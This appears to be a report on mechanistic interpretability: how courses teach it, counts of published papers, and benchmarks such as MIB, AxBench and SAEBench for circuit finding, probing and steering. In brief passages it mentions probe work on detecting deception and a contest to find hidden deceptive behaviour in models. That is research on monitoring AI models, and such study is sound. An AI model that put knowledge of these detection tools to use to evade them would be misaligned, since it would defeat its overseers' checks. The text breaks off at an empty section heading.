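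The university readings go back further than ARENA's. Northeastern's class reads a 2017 paper on attribution and, in the week on probes, Hewitt and Liang's 2019 paper, the source of the shuffled-label control. For ARENA's new probe exercises, McDougall chose two much more recent works, a paper by Marks and Tegmark and a study of deception by Apollo Research. A learner can therefore build a good probe without encountering the older arguments about what probes prove, unless the exercise or a teacher supplies them.

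Most of these programmes include little linguistics. Northeastern suggests it as one of several fields for projects, with topics such as politeness and evidentiality (how speakers show the way they know something). ARENA's MI week uses language mostly as a source of convenient test cases. Neither ARENA nor Stanford lists verb agreement, which early NLP interpretability researchers studied heavily, as a named topic.

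Nanda is the most explicit about what not to study. He calls small improvements to SAEs a fad that is nearly over, and includes some of his own papers in that criticism. *Unit 4* of BlueDot Impact's online AI safety course goes further by assigning an article called "The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability".

Universities, in turn, borrow from ARENA. Bau's laboratory publishes monthly puzzles in which people reverse-engineer a tiny network, and its *Mech Interp Puzzles* credits a similar ARENA series as the inspiration.

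### Access, enrolment and careers

Northeastern's students use NDIF from the start, entering an NDIF key in Google Colab in *Neural Mechanics Week 1* (Bau, 2026). The course schedule mentions only the logit lens and Neuronpedia for the early exercises, though Workbench, NDIF's code-free website, would also suit them. It's unclear how widely teachers have adopted Workbench.

Northeastern has posted videos for its first six lectures. Stanford chose not to record the first half of CS 221M because the course was new, and let guest speakers decide whether to share their talks. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has published guest lectures from Ganguli's course. It also employs Geiger and the course manager of CS 221M, so it is helping to train students it might later want to hire.

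More than 200 people applied to CS 221M, far more than the instructors expected. The instructors enlarged the class but said they lacked the staff, project mentors and computing resources to take everyone. This is good evidence of demand at Stanford, where interest in AI is unusually strong, but it doesn't show how many students finished the course or went on to do research.

ARENA publishes more about careers. By the end of its 2026 course, nearly all the participants were applying for full-time jobs in AI safety or planned to. In its call for applicants, ARENA (2025) says that earlier participants went on to MATS, Apollo Research, the evaluation organisation METR and UK AISI, but it gives no numbers. ARENA also selects people partly for how likely they are to work in AI safety, so many participants might have found such jobs without the course. Northeastern has invited its students to join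 a study of learning outcomes, which could show what students gained from the course more directly than job plans do.

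## Counts of papers, citations and research topics

Published counts of mechanistic interpretability papers differ, but all show rapid growth. For 2024, a database search found 23 papers and a keyword study of five large conferences found 27. A survey that used a language model to classify papers implies about 61 that year at only three of those conferences.

### Counting by keyword

For *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) collected 80,814 main-track papers published at ACL, CVPR, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2017 to 2025. They used a program called KeyBERT to pick topic phrases from each title and, where available, the authors' keywords, then merged different forms of the same phrase using a fixed vocabulary.

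By one count of conference papers, 13 were on mechanistic interpretability (MI) in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. The number grew 3.7-fold from 2024 to 2025, but the conferences also grew, from 14,399 papers to 19,800. MI's share of all papers rose 2.7-fold, from 0.19% to 0.51%. Several other topics grew faster. Papers on "reasoning", for example, went from 47 to 216.

Similar phrases were not fully merged, so "large language model" and "large language models" appear as separate topics in the final ranking. Counting a single label gives 1,296 language-model papers in 2025, while counting every keyword that contains "language model" gives 3,720. The MI figures could be too low for the same reason, since a paper labelled only "sparse autoencoder" wouldn't count.

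Khanbayov and Kurban suggest that MI could reach 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027. MI passed their test for topics about to surge, which selects recent, fast-growing topics at three or more of the five conferences. When they applied the test to 2022 data, only 19 of the 71 topics it selected went on to triple. That is twice the success rate of random selection, but still a weak basis for expecting MI to triple.

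### Counting with a language model

For *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues searched abstracts from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR for words such as "explainable" and "interpretability". They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to select papers mainly about explaining machine learning models, which left 617. They then used it to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper, including whether it claimed to be primarily about mechanistic interpretability.

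Mechanistic interpretability accounted for 19% of the papers. Concept-based explanations, which include SAEs, were the largest category at 31%. Feature attribution, which scores each part of an input by its effect on the output, accounted for 18%. The categories overlap, so an SAE paper could count as both concept-based and mechanistic.

Moshkovitz and colleagues describe their sample as papers from 2023 and 2024, but it includes ICLR 2025, perhaps because authors submitted those papers in 2024. Their appendix gives the MI share at each conference. The MI paper counts below are the whole numbers that fit those percentages, and the last column uses Khanbayov and Kurban's totals for accepted papers.

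| Conference | Explainability papers | Share on MI | MI papers | MI as share of all accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2023 | 113 | 17.7% | 20 | 0.6% |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 124 | 23.4% | 29 | 0.7% |
| ICML 2023 | 38 | 7.9% | 3 | 0.2% |
| ICML 2024 | 81 | 17.3% | 14 | 0.5% |
| ICLR 2024 | 92 | 19.6% | 18 | 0.8% |
| ICLR 2025 | 163 | 30.1% | 49 | 1.3% |

The headline figure of 19% is the average of the six percentages, so the 38 papers from ICML 2023 count as much as the 163 from ICLR 2025. If all the papers are pooled, 133 of them, or 22%, are on mechanistic interpretability.

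To check the language model, the researchers themselves answered 25 randomly chosen questions about papers and agreed with it on 22 (88%). With so few answers, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be between 70% and 96%. The sample also averages just over one answer for each of the 20 questions, so it provides almost no evidence of how well the model recognises MI.

The researchers applied the same questions to papers from two conferences in 2025. The MI share was 27% at ACL and 8% at CVPR, the computer vision conference. Those percentages are consistent with 15 of 56 papers and 2 of 26, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. The lower share at CVPR does match the vision workshop organisers' impression that most MI research was about language.

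### Why the counts differ

Of the 617 papers, 19%, or about 117, are on MI, more than four times the 27 that Khanbayov and Kurban found for 2024. Part of the gap exists because the 617 papers come from three years of conferences. Only 61 of the MI papers in the table are from 2024.

That still leaves 61 papers in one count and 27 in the keyword study. The choice of conferences can't explain the difference, since the keyword study covered the same three conferences and two more, and so should have found more papers.

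The text each study searched is a more likely cause. A keyword study would miss a paper like the one that introduced ROME, which doesn't have "mechanistic interpretability" in its title, unless the authors listed the phrase as a keyword. A language model could identify the paper's subject from its experiments.

The counts also depend on how MI is defined. The keyword study counts papers that use the label. Gemini classified papers by whether they were presented as being about MI, but the question didn't define the term, so Gemini could have applied any of the four meanings that Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish, including those that don't require a causal test.

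Gemini's mistakes could also account for the whole gap. If only 27 of the 297 explainability papers from 2024 were about MI, and Gemini found them all but also wrongly classified 34 of the other 270 (13%) as MI, the total would be 61. In the check of 25 answers, the researchers disagreed with Gemini 12% of the time. It is unlikely that nearly all its mistakes on this question were false positives, but the check was too small to rule that out.

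The Web of Science search by Kowalska and Kwaśnicka gave the lowest count. Adding "neural networks" to the search term excluded relevant papers as well as irrelevant ones. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report 23 papers for two different searches, one for "mechanistic interpretability" alone and one with "machine learning" added, which makes the count hard to reproduce. By comparison, a search for "explainable artificial intelligence" returned 1,963 publications for 2024.

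The three methods agree much better on growth than on totals:

| Method | 2023 | 2024 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Science search | 9 | 23 | 2.6 times |
| Keywords at five conferences | 13 | 27 | 2.1 times |
| Language model, NeurIPS and ICML only | 23 | 43 | 1.9 times |

Each method is prone to different errors, so their agreement is good evidence that the number of papers on MI grew quickly. Some of the growth may still come from researchers adopting the label for work they were already doing. Such relabelling would affect the first two methods most, and they do show faster growth than the third, but the numbers are too small to measure the effect. Submissions to the field's workshop also rose more than fivefold between 2024 and 2026, though its organisers had changed who could submit.

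Interest in AI safety was growing at the same time. According to *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, the share of accepted papers on safety at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS increased more than 25-fold from 2019 to 2026, with an especially large rise between 2023 and 2024. Interpretability was the largest area within safety. MI could therefore have grown because more researchers wanted to work on safety, whether or not universities had changed anything about MI itself.

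### Interpretability in NLP up to 2024

Two studies of language research provide an earlier baseline. Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, retrieved 14,676 papers from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research, and used a language model to select 2,009 about interpreting language systems and sort them by approach. One of the researchers checked 100 papers by hand and found more than 90% of the labels correct, a much stronger validation than the check of 25 answers.

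MI accounted for about 12% of the interpretability papers within NLP and was rare in fields such as medicine and social science. Probing was a separate category with another 12%. Counting probing as MI, as Sharkey and colleagues do, would roughly double the MI figure.

The labels also leave it unclear how much of the research was causal. The model classified only 5.2% of the NLP papers as using a causal method. Even if all of those papers were on MI, they would make up less than half of the MI papers. Either most MI research didn't meet the narrow technical definition, or the model didn't label activation patching as causal when the abstract didn't use the word "causal".

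Calderon and Reichart found that the mix of approaches in NLP had been fairly stable for a decade before large language models changed it. Explanation in ordinary language, where a model describes its own reasoning, gained the most. It accounted for 31% of the papers on large language models in 2023 and 2024, compared with 11% of other papers. MI accounted for 15% of the papers on large language models and 11% of the others.

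*From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) used a broader category, "interpretability and analysis", which includes any paper that aims to deepen understanding of how language systems behave or work. At ACL and EMNLP, the two leading NLP conferences, the number of such papers rose from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, the fastest growth of any conference track that had existed since 2020. Most of this growth came before the MI community began to publish at academic conferences, so it can't have been the main cause.

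The researchers also built a network of 185,384 papers linked by citations. To compare tracks, they calculated the probability that a random interpretability paper has more citations than a random paper from another track in the same year:

CSI = P(citations of A > citations of B).

A score of 50% means that neither group has an advantage. Unlike an average, the score can't be dominated by one famous paper. If one paper in a group of ten has 10,000 citations and the rest have none, the group averages 1,000, but it scores only 10% against a group whose papers all have five. In 2023, interpretability papers scored 57.1% against machine translation, and only the ethics and large language model tracks scored higher. Most citations to interpretability papers came from other areas of NLP, but the same was true of other tracks.

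Citations don't show that anyone relied on the findings. Semantic Scholar's automatic labels marked 22 of the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability as highly influenced by some interpretability work. Less well-known research relied more on interpretability. Of 456 papers outside the field that were highly influenced by one of its ten most-cited works, over a third proposed new methods.

Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people in NLP, of whom 61% didn't work on interpretability and 133 considered it important. The respondents generally thought progress in NLP would have been slower without it, but still possible. Those who worked on interpretability rated its contribution lower than the others did, possibly because they knew the weaker papers. When respondents were asked what was missing, a quarter of the answers mentioned a unified understanding, and a tenth mentioned agreement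 on reliable methods. The researchers had advertised the survey through mailing lists, social media and their own contacts, and people with a favourable view of interpretability may have been more likely to respond.

### What practitioners use

A second survey, by Moshkovitz and colleagues, asked 34 researchers and practitioners which methods they had used in a recent project that involved explaining a model. Although the survey was about practical use, 71% of the respondents worked in universities and 18% in industry.

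Feature attribution was by far the most common choice, used by 24 of the 34 respondents (71%), though only 18% of the papers were about it. Four respondents (11.8%) had used mechanistic interpretability, compared with its 19% share of papers. This second gap is much less clear, because with a sample this small the true percentage of users could be anywhere from about 5% to 27%.

Just over half of the respondents had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 47% because it was popular. Only 29% mentioned rigorous research. Calderon and Reichart similarly argue that LIME and SHAP, two attribution methods, are popular outside NLP partly because their software is convenient. If ease of use matters this much, tools such as Neuronpedia and Workbench may do more to spread MI beyond its researchers than a better theory of circuits.

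About 44% of respondents didn't know how to check the quality of the explanations they produced. Nearly a quarter either hadn't checked whether their explanations were correct or had assumed they were because they matched expectations. These figures cover every kind of method, and the four respondents who used mechanistic interpretability are too few to analyse separately.

### New methods and language models

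Of the explainability papers in the language-model survey, 77% proposed a new method as their main contribution. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider this a sign that the field has its priorities wrong. The share hardly changed as MI grew, going from 75% to 80% at both NeurIPS and ICLR and from 76% to 75% at ICML, while MI's share of the same papers rose by 6 to 11 percentage points.

The survey doesn't report how many of the MI papers proposed new methods. Gemini had to choose between a new method and an analysis of existing ones, but the study of subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B fits neither description well because its main subject is a model. It is also hard to say whether 77% is unusual without figures from before 2023 or from other areas of machine learning.

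Only 11% of the papers formally defined "explanation" or "interpretability", and 11% tested explanations on people. The second figure is a poor measure of MI research, because a user study is important for a method meant to help doctors but wouldn't show whether a circuit is correct. Moshkovitz and colleagues say they mainly criticize methods that claim to help users, not research that studies a model's internals to advance science.

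Faithfulness is more relevant, and 56% of the papers claimed to test it. However, Gemini recorded only the claims, so a weak test counted as much as a strong one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a pilot study that also tries to judge the evidence. The study compares the wording of 186 claims in MI papers with the strength of the methods behind them, ranking observed correlations below interventions. A paper that says a neuron "causes" an answer but reports only a correlation would be overclaiming. The papers were not a formal sample, so the results can't be used to estimate how common overclaiming is.

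The clearest change in subject matter is the shift to language models. In Calderon and Reichart's sample, the share of NLP interpretability papers that used a large language model rose from 2.5% in 2022 to 66.7% in 2024. At ICML, the share of explainability papers with applications in language rose from 11% to 32% between 2023 and 2024, and at NeurIPS the share with applications in vision fell from 58% to 44%. But AI research as a whole was also shifting to language models, so interpretability researchers would probably have turned to them even without rewards for publishing. Khanbayov and Kurban found fewer than 340 papers a year with a language-model keyword before 2023, and 3,720 in 2025.

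### Papers missing from the counts

The conference counts include only accepted papers, so they can be misleading about what researchers choose to work on. Suppose half of all submissions propose a new method, and reviewers accept 30% of those but only 15% of the rest. Two-thirds of accepted papers would then propose a new method, although only half of submissions did. A high share of new methods among accepted papers could therefore reflect the preferences of reviewers, authors, or both.

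The counts also leave out the blogs and forums where the MI community published most of its early work. Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge this, and also excluded BlackboxNLP and the machine learning conferences. As a result, no study compares the community's work before it entered academic publishing with its work afterwards.

A better test would apply the same questions to Alignment Forum posts from 2020 to 2023, later papers by the same people, and accepted and rejected ICLR submissions. It would also need a comparison group, such as MI researchers who stayed at companies and rarely submitted to conferences. If both groups moved towards new methods and language models at the same rate, academic publishing would be an unlikely cause.

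## Shared benchmarks that compare methods

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a fixed way of scoring the answers. If everyone uses the same benchmark, readers can tell whether a new method beats an old one without trusting the comparison in the new method's own paper.

For years, researchers typically tested a new method for finding circuits on one or two tasks in one or two models, using a score they chose themselves. They also used "faithfulness" in two ways, as Mueller, Geiger and colleagues point out in *MIB* (2025). Some meant how well a circuit performs a task, and others meant how closely it copies the full model, including its mistakes. A circuit that does the task better than the full model is excellent by the first definition but flawed by the second.

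A deeper difficulty is that nobody knows the correct circuit for Llama, so researchers can't check an interpretability method's answer the way they check an image classifier's output against labels that people gave the photographs.

### Models with a known answer

One way to test an interpretability method is to build a model whose circuit is already known and check whether the method finds it. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short human-readable program into the weights of a working transformer, so researchers know what each component does. Compiled models are far simpler than trained ones, though, and Tracr's developers doubt that anyone will ever compile a full language model this way.

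*InterpBench* (2024) presents 86 small transformers trained to follow circuits generated by Tracr. These models are somewhat more realistic because their weights come from training, yet the correct circuits are still known. On these models, the ACDC method was substantially better at finding the true circuit than Subnetwork Probing. Its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, a faster method that also did well in later tests.

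Each InterpBench model runs a single algorithm, whereas a language model does many things at once. The developers therefore argue that a method that can't find the right circuit in these models won't give faithful results in a leading language model. This is plausible, but one of MIB's results casts doubt on it.

### MIB's tasks and models

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) tests methods mainly on ordinary language models. It has two tracks, one for finding circuits and one for finding where a model represents a particular variable. Its 23 authors include Bau, Belinkov and Wiegreffe, and none lists a company affiliation.

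Both tracks use the same four tasks. Many researchers had already studied two of them, the Mary-and-John sentences and two-digit arithmetic. The other two are multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, which the prompt states, and the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of school science questions. Mueller and colleagues chose these two because hardly anyone had studied them. If everyone develops methods on the same sentences, the methods may improve only on those sentences.

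The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, plus a model that the team trained to contain a known circuit for the Mary-and-John task. Some combinations of model and task aren't worth testing. GPT-2 small completes 92% of the Mary-and-John sentences correctly but gets only 6% of the colour questions right, so it has little ability on the colour task for a method to explain.

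Each test item comes with fixed altered inputs for patching, because the altered input partly defines the task. If it swaps in a random name, the experiment tests for components that make "Mary" more likely than that name, and these may not be the ones that make "Mary" more likely than "John". Anyone can submit results to a public leaderboard, which scores them on hidden test data. For the Mary-and-John task, the hidden data contains names and objects that don't appear in the public test set.

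### Scoring a circuit

MIB defines faithfulness as

f = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(ablated)) / (*m*(full model) − *m*(ablated)),

where *m* measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the altered input's answer. "Ablated" means that every component has the activation it would have on the altered input, and "circuit" means that only the components outside the circuit do.

Suppose the full model scores 4, the ablated model scores −2 and the circuit scores 2.8. Then

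f = (2.8 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 4.8 / 6 = 0.8,

so the circuit recovers 80% of the difference. If the circuit left out a head that normally suppresses the right answer, it might score 5.2, and f would be 1.2.

Any method can reach f = 1 by including the whole model. Mueller and colleagues therefore measure f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and calculate two areas from the resulting curve. If *k* is the share of connections in the circuit, the circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and the circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1:

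CPR = ∫₀¹ f(*k*) d*k*  CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(*k*)| d*k*

A high CPR is good, and the best possible CMD is 0. Here is an invented example with only four sizes, joined by straight lines:

| | f at 0% | f at 10% | f at 50% | f at 100% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Method B | 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1 | 1.16 | 0.24 |

Method B scores better on CPR because its circuits outperform the full model, while Method A scores better on CMD because its circuits behave more like the full model. CPR is therefore more useful for finding what helps a model succeed, and CMD for explaining everything the model does, including its errors.

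A method gains little on either area by finding very small circuits. Each percentage point of circuit size has equal weight, so circuits with more than half of the model's connections make up half of the range. If one method needs 0.2% of the connections for a perfect score and another needs 1%, the second circuit is five times as large and much harder to read, but the two methods' CMD scores differ by less than 0.01.

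### Which methods found the best circuits

Exact activation patching tests every connection separately, which takes too long on larger models. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once. Integrated gradients improve the estimate by repeating it at several points between the original and altered inputs or activations. Mask optimization instead trains a mask over all the connections together, with a penalty for each connection it keeps.

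The first column of the table gives the probability that a method ranks a random connection from the known circuit above a random one from outside it, so guessing would score about 0.5 and higher is better. The other columns give CMD scores.

| Method | Known circuit | Mary and John, GPT-2 | Mary and John, Qwen | Colour questions, Qwen | Easy science, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
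| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| With integrated gradients (inputs) | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| With integrated gradients (activations) | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Mask optimization | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

Attribution patching with integrated gradients on the inputs did best on average across CPR and CMD. Mask optimization was competitive but needed too much memory for the larger models. Information flow routes, which compare vectors without intervening on the model, usually beat random circuits but did much worse than the best methods.

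The attribution methods in the table also had an advantage because they found circuits using the same kind of altered input that the benchmark uses to score those circuits. When the team used average activations instead, attribution patching's CMD on GPT-2 rose from 0.03 to 0.29.

Exact patching had the best score on GPT-2 but did worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run it on too few examples because it was so slow. It also tests each connection alone, so it can miss effects that depend on several connections. Whatever the cause, the result casts some doubt on InterpBench's worst-case argument, because either a method can fail on a small constructed model and still work on a real one, or a circuit can have an excellent faithfulness score and still be wrong.

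Later researchers can save time by reusing MIB's scores. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests a newer attribution method, RelP, on MIB's Llama tasks and takes the existing methods' scores from the MIB paper.

### Finding a variable with distributed alignment search

A circuit shows which parts of a model matter for a task, but not what those parts represent. The second track uses causal abstraction to test explanations of what they represent. In this theory, a simple causal model faithfully summarizes a network if changing a variable in the simple model has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

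For example, people learn at school to add two-digit numbers by adding the units, carrying a one if necessary, and then adding the tens. A causal model of this procedure has a "carry" variable, which is 1 for 17 + 25 and 0 for 30 + 47. If a language model adds in the same way, some part of its activations should represent the carry.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for that part as follows:

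1. Choose a layer and a word position. The activation there is a vector **h**.
2. Choose a few random directions at right angles to one another. These are the first guess at where **h** represents the carry.
3. Run the model on 17 + 25 and on 30 + 47. In the first run, replace the part of **h** that lies along the chosen directions with the corresponding part from the second run, and leave the rest of **h** alone.
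4. Work out what the causal model predicts. With the carry changed from 1 to 0, 17 + 25 gives 32.
5. Adjust the directions to make the language model more likely to answer 32. Its weights stay fixed.
6. Repeat with many pairs of sums, then test the directions on new pairs.

With a single direction **r** of length 1, step 3 is

**h**′ = **h**₁ + ((**h**₂ − **h**₁) · **r**) **r**.

For instance, let **h**₁ = (3, 1), **h**₂ = (1, 5) and **r** = (0.6, 0.8). The components of **h**₁ and **h**₂ along **r** are 2.6 and 4.6, so the swap moves **h**₁ by 2 in that direction, to (4.2, 2.6). Anything the model represents at right angles to **r** is unchanged.

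The score is the percentage of swaps after which the language model gives the answer the causal model predicts. MIB uses this measure for every task except Mary and John, where it compares numerical scores.

### Supervised search beats SAE features

DAS needs a causal model to train on, so it is a supervised method. SAEs learn their features without one. To compare them, Mueller and colleagues took ready-made SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope and trained a mask to choose the features that best matched each variable. They did the same with plain neurons, by which they mean the individual numbers in an activation. These are the percentages for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

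| Method | Science answer | Position of the colour answer | Continent of a city | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 88 (99) | 77 (91) | 75 (83) | 54 (65) |
| Selected neurons | 85 (100) | 66 (73) | 68 (80) | 47 (58) |
| Selected SAE features | 74 (94) | 58 (65) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
| Whole activation | 68 (100) | 46 (68) | 53 (62) | 35 (45) |

The continent test comes from RAVEL, an earlier benchmark that MIB includes in this track. RAVEL requires a method to change, for example, the model's answer about a city's continent without changing its answers about the city's country or language.

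Swapping the whole activation works perfectly for the science answer in the best layer because it copies everything, including the answer. It does much worse when the task is to change one property and keep the others. DAS had the highest average in all four columns. Mueller and colleagues don't find this surprising, since DAS was the only method that built its features for each variable.

The comparison between SAE features and neurons is more informative because the researchers used the same kind of training to select both. The SAE features did no better than the neurons. An SAE is supposed to separate concepts that neurons mix together, but using one didn't help for these variables.

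No method reliably found the carry, and Gemma's results were at chance. The models may not carry a one at all, or they may represent the carry in a way that linear directions can't capture.

### The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task

A shared task is a competition in which research teams work on the same problem and compare results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes one that used MIB. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits, and one team entered two methods for finding variables.

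The competing teams came from a few connected groups. Eight people worked on both the variable team and one of the circuit teams, and another circuit team included two of the organisers, Arad and Belinkov. The hidden test data gave some protection against unfair advantage.

Mondorf and colleagues' best entry averaged the scores of three kinds of attribution patching and a mask method that started from attribution scores. On the Mary and John task with GPT-2, its CPR was 2.43, compared with 2.30 for exact patching and 1.85 for the best attribution baseline.

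Nikankin and colleagues noticed that a connection could seem helpful in one sample and harmful in another. They resampled the training data and dropped connections whose effect kept changing sign, then controlled how many helpful connections each circuit included. On the Mary-and-John task with Llama, their method reached a CPR of 2.39, compared with 2.08 for the best baseline. But on the colour questions with Llama, its CMD was 0.45, far worse than the 0.09 of ordinary attribution patching.

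The third circuit team, Brunello and colleagues, traced whole paths through the model instead of single connections. On the same task, their method's CMD was 0.02 for GPT-2 and 0.57 for Qwen.

Arad and colleagues conclude that there was no clear winner. Many cells in their results tables are empty because teams didn't submit every combination of model and task, and the organisers didn't compare running times. Some of the leading CMD scores differ by only 0.01, and the tables give no margins of error.

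Gains on the variable track were larger. Hirlimann and colleagues added curved transformations to DAS during training. On Llama, average accuracy rose from 75% to 84% for a city's continent and from 58% to 70% for its country. The simpler of their two methods did no better than DAS on the carry (53% against 54%).

The organisers warn that a flexible transformation, like a powerful probe, might itself compute the variable instead of finding it in the model. The simpler method did about as well as the more flexible one, which is mildly reassuring, but Arad and colleagues say the field needs more controls.

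### AxBench

MIB tests whether researchers can locate things inside a model. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the results help detect a concept in a text and steer a model to write about it.

The researchers took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from the labels of Gemma Scope's SAE features, and had a language model write examples with and without each concept. The detection test includes difficult negative examples, which use a related word in a different sense. For the steering test, Gemma answered ordinary instructions while the researchers altered its activations. A second language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on its use of the concept, its relevance to the instruction and its fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and a single 0 makes the score 0.

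| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

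Difference in means, the calculation from Nanda's exercise on happy and sad prompts, beat the SAEs on both tests. Asking the model to include the concept worked better than any change to its activations.

The detection test may be too easy, since a program that only counted words scored 0.914. The SAE's low score also depended heavily on its labels. When the researchers used training examples to choose a feature, its detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, almost level with the other methods, but its steering did not improve. The probe was likewise excellent at detection and very poor at steering.

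Wu and colleagues blame the SAEs' poor performance partly on Neuronpedia's automatic labels, which tend to describe individual words instead of broader ideas. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested this explanation by matching SAE features to the tags people put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and keeping the best matches. Steering with these features came close to AxBench's published LoRA score on several forums, but still scored lower than prompting.

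That is good evidence that poor labels had hurt the SAEs. It is weaker evidence that SAEs can match LoRA, because Jørgensen and Hansen compared them with LoRA's old score on AxBench's original concepts. Prompting also did better on the new concepts, possibly because they were simpler, so LoRA might have done better too.

### SAEBench and its audit

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with one another. Researchers had usually judged a new SAE by how accurately it reconstructs activations with a given number of active units. But an SAE with unlimited units could reconstruct every possible activation perfectly by assigning each one its own unit, without explaining anything.

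SAEBench has eight measures, including accuracy on labelled concepts, how well a language model can describe the units, and whether the SAE can be used to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Another measure detects units that unexpectedly fail to respond to some examples of their concept. A unit for "starts with S" might respond to 95% of such words but miss the rest because more specific units respond to them instead.

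The researchers trained over 200 SAEs of seven types. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested sets of features, were slightly worse than other types at reconstruction but did best on five of the eight measures. Their advantage in separating concepts grew with SAE size.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited SAEBench, which he had helped to create. He scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds and calculated how large a difference between two single scores must be to be reliable. The threshold was 0.008 for one of the best measures, a set of probes on 113 datasets that was added after the benchmark's publication. For targeted probe perturbation, which tests whether removing the units for one concept leaves similar concepts intact, the threshold was 0.083 at one common setting, where the SAE's average score was only 0.094.

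Scores on targeted probe perturbation and a related measure, spurious correlation removal, also fell at their largest setting as SAEs trained for longer. Taken at face value, these scores would rank an untrained SAE above a trained one. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using either measure to evaluate SAEs.

He then trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs, each from three random starting points. On about ten of the measures and settings, each starting point produced a different winner. Only seven of 34 reliably distinguished the four designs, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues had required their measures to be reproducible, but fixing the random seed only ensures that everyone gets the same number, not that the number is a good guide to quality.

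The audit also affects other benchmarks, such as CE-Bench, which is listed in BlackboxNLP's *Accepted Papers*. CE-Bench evaluates SAEs with pairs of contrasting stories and doesn't use a language model as a judge. Its developers cite a correlation of over 70% with SAEBench as evidence that it works, but that correlation supports CE-Bench only where SAEBench is reliable.

Chanin also used SynthSAEBench, an artificial test that generates activations from 16,384 known features, so researchers can check directly which ones an SAE has recovered. As with Tracr's compiled models, the drawback is that the activations don't come from a real language model.

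### What a leaderboard can establish

One objection to these benchmarks is that supervised methods start with an advantage. DAS is trained on the same kind of swap used to score it, and most of AxBench's methods learn from labelled examples. Someone who doesn't yet know what a model represents can't use either approach. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that SAEs and supervised methods could complement each other.

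The objection doesn't apply to MIB's comparison of SAEs with neurons, though, because both had the same supervision. Many practical projects also start with a known concept. A company that wants to detect requests for bomb-making instructions, for example, can reasonably choose whichever method detects them best.

Leaderboards can also encourage researchers to chase small gains, even when those gains are noise. Hidden test data and unfamiliar tasks make it harder to tune a method to the benchmark, but they don't show whether a gain is larger than chance would produce. Chanin's thresholds do, and MIB's leaderboard would be more useful with similar ones, especially because circuit discovery can be unstable.

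Discovering something unexpected is much harder to score. MIB and AxBench specify the behaviour or concept in advance. One SAEBench test measures whether a language model can describe randomly chosen units, but an accurate description scores equally well whether the feature is obvious or surprising. The competition that Schmidt Sciences described, in which teams search for deceptive behaviour without knowing what it is, would be a better test of discovery, but repeating it for every new method would be expensive.

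Circuit benchmarks have mostly measured whether a method finds the right components, leaving people to explain what those components do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) introduces a benchmark, built on InterpBench, that tests whether AI agents can explain the parts of a circuit and how they work together.

MIB's arithmetic results show why the extra step is needed. On Llama 3.1, attribution patching with integrated gradients had a CMD of 0.00, so its circuits matched the full model almost perfectly on addition and subtraction. But the best attempt to find the carry in the same model succeeded on only 65% of swaps. The leaderboard can show that one method locates the components used for arithmetic better than another, on these sums and by this score, but a good score doesn't mean that anyone knows how Llama adds.

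## Replications and statistical tests of published results

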